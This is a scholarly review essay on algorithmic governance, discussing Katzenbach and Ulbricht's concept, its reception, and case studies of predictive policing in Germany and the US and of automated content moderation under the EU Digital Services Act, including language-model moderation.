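Aneesh goes furthest in treating software as a form of rule in its own right. Gritsenko and Wood more cautiously write that a separate algorithmic mode of governance does not exist yet, and they agree with reviewers that somebody always uses an algorithm for some purpose. But they expect software to become central enough for the mode to deserve its own name. Katzenbach and Ulbricht put more weight on jurisdictions, interests and resistance, but they also hold that digital technologies order society "in a specific way", so the disagreement is partly one of degree.

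The SCHUFA case supports their emphasis on institutions. The Court changed what a credit agency may owe the people it scores without altering the agency's code. A defender of Aneesh could answer that such scores had sorted borrowers for years before any European judge examined them. Both points seem right. Software can explain much of how a system works from day to day, but what people can do about it depends much more on the law.

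Katzenbach and Ulbricht differ more sharply from Yeung on intention. Suppose claimants learn that changing bank accounts raises their fraud score, so they stay with banks that serve them badly. Yeung would treat this as an unintended consequence of regulation, while Katzenbach and Ulbricht would treat it as part of the social order the system produces, as much as the fraud checks are.

Whether investigators study a single decision or an order also affects what they find. An auditor could read 500 flagged claims one by one and judge every flag defensible. If 400 of them came from two poor districts, the office would still have changed how the city treats those districts, and no claimant could discover this from their own file. Article 22 gives the claimant a remedy, but finding the pattern requires studying the whole arrangement.

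The accounts also differ on what algorithms do to politics. In Danaher's account, people gradually lose the ability to take part, and in Gritsenko and Wood's, the important choices move to a stage that most people never see. Both describe a kind of depoliticisation. Katzenbach and Ulbricht also expect conflict, as in the SCHUFA case, where a quarrel over one loan became a dispute about credit scoring across the EU. Depoliticisation and conflict can follow one another in the same system. A score may look like a technical detail until it harms somebody with the time and legal help to fight it. Many people have neither, so there are probably more grievances than public disputes.

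### How scholars have cited the paper

On 28 June 2026, RePEc, an index of economics research, listed 16 works that cite "Algorithmic governance". Two are the German and English versions of one discussion paper by Ulrich Dolata, and Ulbricht wrote or co-wrote two others, which leaves 13 separate works by other people. A second RePEc record for the paper listed ten citing works a month earlier, all among these 16.

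The real total must be higher. A 2022 article by Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues, for instance, quotes the paper's definition but isn't on RePEc's list, probably because much of this research appears in journals outside economics. However, Gritsenko and Wood didn't cite the paper in their 2020 article on algorithmic governance, and took a definition from Michael Latzer and Noemi Festic instead.

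Judging by their titles, about five of the 13 works concern government, including tax administration and digital surveillance, and another five concern platforms, including app stores. This modestly supports the hope that the concept would bring separate fields together. Researchers in both areas have read the paper, though they may not be reading each other's work.

Four of the works date from 2025, and none from 2026. Bik Che Lam and colleagues write about health inequities among migrant domestic workers in Hong Kong, and Virginia Springer and colleagues write about platforms in industrial markets. Muhammad Sukri Bin Ramli proposes automating tariff exemptions with text recognition and large language models. Hannah Trittin-Ulbrich and colleagues discuss digital responsibility in organisations. None of the four has "algorithmic governance" in its title, which suggests that they use the paper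 as background rather than as their main subject.

Ulbricht and Yeung use the paper as a guide to the literature, citing it for the range of overlapping research on algorithms, from computer science to the study of public services. Martín Tironi and Diego Rivera Lisboa (2023) extend the concept of algorithmic governance to the Chilean state's use of AI in environmental governance, a field outside the three sectors that Katzenbach and Ulbricht survey, and propose the term "eco-algorithmic governance".

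Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) cites the paper in a "shallow defence" of technocracy by AI. He imagines a system that can make better policy than people can, and considers objections about participation, legitimacy, the amorality of machines, transparency and accountability. He concludes that they don't defeat the idea, provided that people keep control over society's fundamental goals and have a backup if the system fails. This is almost the reverse of Danaher's conclusion. Sætra's argument depends on a clean division between the goals people would choose and the means they would leave to the machine. Katzenbach and Ulbricht's account gives reasons to doubt that division, since a technical setting such as the fraud score's threshold can be a political choice.

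## What predictive policing and automated content moderation show

In 2019, Katzenbach and Ulbricht used two short case studies, predictive policing by state agencies and automated content moderation by private companies, to show that algorithmic governance is multiple, contingent and contested. Both the law and the software have changed considerably since then, so later events are a fairer test of that conclusion than the original cases.

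### Forecasting places and scoring people

Predictive policing software forecasts either places or people. Forecasts about places often start from near-repeat theory, which holds that burglars tend to return to the same area soon after a successful break-in. The police record where, when and how a burglary happened, and the software compares this record with earlier ones. If the burglary fits the pattern of a professional series, the software marks the surrounding streets as risky for several days. A planner then decides whether to send a patrol. The software doesn't score individual residents, but all of them may see more police.

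Some predictive policing systems score individuals using records about them. The best-known example, the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, used arrests, past victimisation and similar records to estimate how likely someone was to become involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department stopped using it in late 2019. A mistaken score can affect how officers treat someone who doesn't know the score exists, which is more serious than the wasted patrol time that usually results from a mistake in a burglary map.

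In 2019, German police forces generally used only data about places and times for predictive policing, according to *From Predictive Policing to Legal Tech* (2019), published by RAV, an association of German lawyers. But they used quite different software. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg bought PRECOBS, a commercial program based on near-repeat theory. Lower Saxony developed a standard program further in-house. North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin built their own systems, which also use other indicators.

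The German states make their own police law, but they coordinate closely and their laws are very similar, as Humanistische Union's *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht* points out. This similarity may explain why the states all kept to place-based prediction, but not why some bought software and others wrote their own. Police forces that rejected or dropped commercial tools said that they wanted control over their data, distrusted black boxes and had to answer to the public.

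The contrast between American systems that score people and European systems that map places has exceptions on both sides. Los Angeles used PredPol, a program that forecast the locations of property crimes. An EU directive of 2016 obliges airlines to send passenger records to the police, who check travellers against risk criteria. Austria alone had recorded about 24 million entries by 2019. European legislators accepted personal assessment at airports, while German police avoided it for burglary, so the purpose of a system seems to matter as much as the country.

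In *Beyond Effectiveness*, Vepřek, Sibert and colleagues (2020) found no conclusive evidence that predictive policing reduces crime. The representatives they interviewed from three German state police forces didn't claim that their programs directly reduced it. The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a PRECOBS pilot in Baden-Württemberg and found moderate effects at best. At least seven German states tried forecasting software, but by December 2022 only Berlin, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia still used it.

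### An algorithmic cage in Berlin

Berlin's KrimPro system forecasts domestic burglaries. It divides the city into about 4,500 400-metre squares and calculates a risk score for each one every day. A square that scores high stays marked for three days. Headquarters staff send colour-coded maps as PDF files to the local police, who use them to plan their operations. These details come from Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French digest of a 2021 study by Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels.

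Lorenz also studied KrimPro with other colleagues. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. They build an ideal type of organisation and call it the algocracy, a word that Aneesh had already used. They set it beside three older types:

- A machine bureaucracy runs on standard routines.
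- A professional bureaucracy relies on trained people who use their judgement.
- An "infocracy" uses information technology to improve the machine bureaucracy.

Their algocracy automates the professional bureaucracy, because software reduces uncertainty to a number and so standardises work that used to depend on experience.

They then used this model to analyse the introduction of KrimPro, and found that the system conditioned officers' professional assessments and centralised control over complex police work. *The algocracy* (Lorenz, 2019), a master's thesis on the same case, adds that rewards and pressure from superiors encouraged officers to use the forecasts, so the software was not the only influence on them. Berlin is also a weaker test of the model than it looks, because Lorenz had already used the case in the thesis to refine the ideal type that the later article applied to it.

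The comparison by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels is more informative. They chose two police forces that had comparable technology but were organised differently, interviewed people at several levels of each, and read policy documents. Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also combines police data with other data and marks risky areas on a map in yellow, orange or red. But the map goes to intelligence specialists, who can select the type of crime and who add their own knowledge before briefing officers on the street. Most of those interviewed found the system helpful, though a minority of the specialists saw no added value.

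In Berlin, by contrast, local staff had no training in KrimPro, saw it as a black box and felt strong pressure to follow it. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels call Berlin's arrangement an "algorithmic cage" and Amsterdam's an "algorithmic colleague". They conclude that algorithms don't impose one model of organisation. Katzenbach and Ulbricht had made a similar argument. The comparison suggests that the software alone doesn't explain Berlin's centralisation.

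However, the tools in the two cities differ. A specialist can adjust Amsterdam's map, while a local officer in Berlin gets a fixed PDF. This difference in design may explain some of the difference between the cage and the colleague. Even if each police organisation chose its design, an officer who joined later would experience that choice as a property of the software.

In the typology, which sorts systems by who decides and how much people can see, KrimPro is trust-based because officers make the decisions but can't see how the score is produced. Amsterdam's system is closer to autonomy-friendly for its specialists, but residents and most of the force can't see how it works. A person decides in both cities, but the typology doesn't capture how freely that person can disagree with the map, which Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels found to be the most important difference.

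### From burglary maps to police data platforms

Police forces have since put more effort into connecting the files they already hold. In *In Palantir we trust?* (2024), Ulbricht and the sociologist Simon Egbert study hessenDATA, a platform that the American company Palantir operates in the German state of Hesse. Such a platform draws records from separate databases and links them through an ontology, a scheme that defines the kinds of things in the data, such as people, cars and phone numbers, and the relations between them. An officer who enters a suspect's number can then see everyone connected to it, so the platform can change whom the police notice without predicting anything.

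Ulbricht and Egbert borrow three features from research on commercial platforms: datafication, modularity and multilaterality. Modularity means that a police force can add components over time, so the system may come to differ from the one a parliament approved. heise online's *Missing link* gives an example of pressure to add components. Hesse is interested in adding AI to its analysis, and staff of the police unit that runs the platform gave a live demonstration at a Palantir event in May 2025. Multilaterality means that several parties, including the company and the agencies, depend on the platform, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

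They found many obstacles to effective regulation in Hesse, including that the state has to oversee itself as well as the company. They draw ideas from recent rules on the liability of online intermediaries, but also argue that ordinary democratic controls matter, such as the separation of powers, public transparency and civil rights.

The Federal Constitutional Court supplied one of those controls on 16 February 2023, when it ruled on the laws that allowed automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. The judges reasoned in three steps:

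1. Automated analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. This holds even if the police collected every record lawfully, because linking the records can produce new knowledge about someone.
2. The seriousness of the interference depends on the data and the method. The Court considered learning systems a particular risk, since people may be unable to trace how they reached a result.
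3. A serious interference needs a correspondingly serious and concrete reason, and both laws set the threshold too low.

The Court struck down Hamburg's provision. It let Hesse keep applying its own provision under restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, and Hesse changed its law in time to keep the platform running. The dispute has since moved to Bavaria, where the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German non-profit, has lodged a constitutional complaint. Its lawyer Franziska Görlitz told DW that the software can draw police attention to victims, people who file complaints and anyone who is in the wrong place.

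Palantir's record elsewhere also suggests that institutions matter a great deal. Norway bought its Gotham software in 2016 to connect 19 police databases and spent close to 100 million kroner (about 14 million US dollars), but the project failed. Denmark's version, POL-INTEL, became fully operational in 2018. Europol used Palantir's software from 2016 to 2021.

Although the product's success varies, it isn't neutral. *A world of Palantir* (2024) describes the Danish platform's ontology as inherently political because it carries ideological and economic choices into police work and shifts skills between officers and the platform. In *A New Operating System of the State*, Mühlhoff summarises a similar argument, developed with Hannah Ruschemeier, that such platforms shape what officials can see and may gradually erode the separation of powers. This is the best reason to doubt a purely institutional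 account, because even if a court sets the threshold for a search, the ontology still affects which links the officer sees.

The typology has trouble with hessenDATA for the same reason. The platform has most of its effect before a person decides anything, when it determines which people come up for a decision. It looks trust-based because a person makes the final decision and the public can see little, but that label leaves out the earlier step.

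Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and penalties since August 2025, though each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover a burglary map such as KrimPro, because the map does not score individuals. The ban's scope therefore depends on how courts interpret "solely". The same word was central to the SCHUFA case on credit scoring, and it is unclear whether judges would read it as broadly here.

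Automated policing has provoked political conflict, although slowly. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes how Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after a decade of use and years of local resistance. Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

Some politicians still frame police use of AI as a technical matter. In 2026, the conservative group in Berlin's parliament proposed an AI system to support police work, such as handling incoming tips (CDU-Fraktion Berlin, 2026). It stressed that people would remain responsible and that the aim was to use existing information efficiently, without new powers. The proposal may be sensible, but the reassurance about existing information is less convincing after the 2023 ruling, in which the Court held that analysing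 such information can itself be a serious intrusion.

### Matching known files and judging new posts

Katzenbach returned to content moderation soon after the 2019 paper with *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020), which distinguishes matching from prediction. This distinction still explains much about which removals cause trouble.

Matching detects copies of files that someone has already judged. For example, once a specialist confirms that an image shows child abuse, software reduces it to a short string of digits called a hash. The platform computes a hash for every new upload and compares it with the stored hashes. Perceptual hashes change only slightly when someone crops or compresses an image, so the software can accept near matches. If a hash has 64 binary digits, the platform might treat two images as the same when at most eight differ. A higher limit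 catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Matching can't recognise new images, and it ignores context, so a terrorist group's video and a news report showing the same clip can both produce a match.

Platforms use prediction to judge posts that nobody has seen before. People label thousands of examples as acceptable or not, and a model trained on those labels estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rules. The platform might remove posts above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a moderator and leave the rest alone.

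When violations are rare, even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million daily posts are hateful, and a model catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It flags 9,000 hateful posts and 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Raising the threshold for flagging would spare many harmless posts but let more hateful ones through. Where to set it is as much a political choice as where to set the threshold for the fraud score.

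Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach worried that automation would again hide the political character of moderation decisions, just as the public had begun to notice it. They also described government pressure as a reason companies and legislators were looking for technical solutions. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, gave large platforms 24 hours to deal with manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint. In this case institutions helped to bring in the technology, because a short deadline makes automation very attractive to a company that receives thousands of complaints, even if the law doesn't require it.

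### What platforms report in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) later regulated the automated systems themselves. Under Article 17, a company that restricts a post or an account must tell the affected user the facts and the legal or contractual ground for the decision, how to seek redress, and whether it used automation. Online platforms also submit these explanations, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) explains that the database records separately whether software detected a post and whether software decided what to do with it. This distinction is useful because a moderator may review what software has found.

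Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months and found that platforms had used automation to detect and decide most cases. But X, formerly Twitter, reported no automation. It's hard to believe that a platform of that size used none, so part of the difference between platforms probably reflects how companies fill in the form.

Later work gives little reason to trust the records more. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* covers 1.58 billion moderation actions by eight large platforms around the 2024 European Parliament election and finds no marked change in how they enforced their rules. Either the platforms didn't adapt to the election or the database didn't record the changes. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that studies still report large differences in what platforms submit. A single EU-wide percentage for automated removals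 would therefore reflect how platforms report as well as how they moderate.

Error rates are even harder to measure. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, and people often use successful appeals as a substitute. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal against 40,000 removals, and the platform restores 12,000 posts. It has reversed 30 per cent of the appealed decisions but only 1.2 per cent of all removals. If 100,000 removals were wrong, the true error rate is 10 per cent, far from both published figures. To estimate that rate, an independent reviewer would need to check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

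The DSA has nevertheless moved automated removal from the out-of-control type towards the licensed one. Users get reasons, the largest platforms undergo independent audits, and a platform may not decide an internal complaint by automated means alone. The last rule also makes removal harder to classify, because software makes the first decision but a person must take part if the user complains. Matching uploads against abuse images fits the typology even less well. It would count as out-of-control because software acts on a secret list, but specialists can manage the list closely and the secrecy protects the victims.

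Companies under the same DSA still report very different practices, which suggests that their own interests and house rules, as well as the state, shape moderation. The database has given critics much to argue about, but it is hard to tell from a billion records of single removals who set the threshold or why, so publication on this scale can obscure a political choice almost as much as secrecy can.

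### Moderation by written instruction

Language models change how a platform turns its policy into decisions. A conventional classifier learns the policy from labelled posts, so changing the policy usually requires new labels and more training. A language model can take the policy as a prompt written in ordinary sentences, so a moderator can allow satire by adding a line. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares using instructions with using examples. Researchers are also testing models that anyone can download, and *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) does this on the social network Bluesky. Such models could matter to small communities that don't want to send their members' posts to a large company.

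In July 2026, platforms were widely testing language models but seldom let them moderate alone. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) attribute this to cost, bias and weaker performance in languages other than English, problems they expect to shrink as models improve. Their more lasting objection is that a prompt can't fully control what a model does. Moderators who disagree about a rule can discuss it and agree on a reading, but a model applies its own reading to thousands of posts before anyone notices that it differs from the moderators' reading.

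The typology's idea of transparency here covers two separate things, whether people can read the instructions and whether they can predict the decisions. Every member of a community could read the prompt, while most users of a conventional classifier have no comparable access. But members still couldn't tell from the prompt how the model would treat a borderline joke.

### How much two cases can prove

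Katzenbach and Ulbricht chose both cases from fields in which they had already worked, which is normal for a short concept paper. Two cases are enough to refute the claim that a technology has the same effects everywhere, but they can't show how much of the variation is due to institutions. Policing and moderation differ in too many ways at once, including who runs the system, how much harm a mistake does and whether the people affected can leave.

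The choice of cases may also make conflict look more common than it is. Police forecasts and deleted posts attract journalists, lawyers and campaigners, but software that sorts tax files or schedules inspections rarely does. A sample of these less publicized systems might show that automation permanently takes decisions out of politics. The later evidence doesn't correct this bias, because researchers tend to study systems that people already argue about. Most of the evidence here also comes from Europe and the United States.

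Better tests would hold either the technology or its institutional setting constant. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels came close to this by comparing similar tools in two police forces. Hesse offers another chance, because the police kept the same platform when the law changed in 2023. If researchers could compare searches from before and after that change, they could see whether officers looked up fewer uninvolved people or only recorded better reasons for looking them up.
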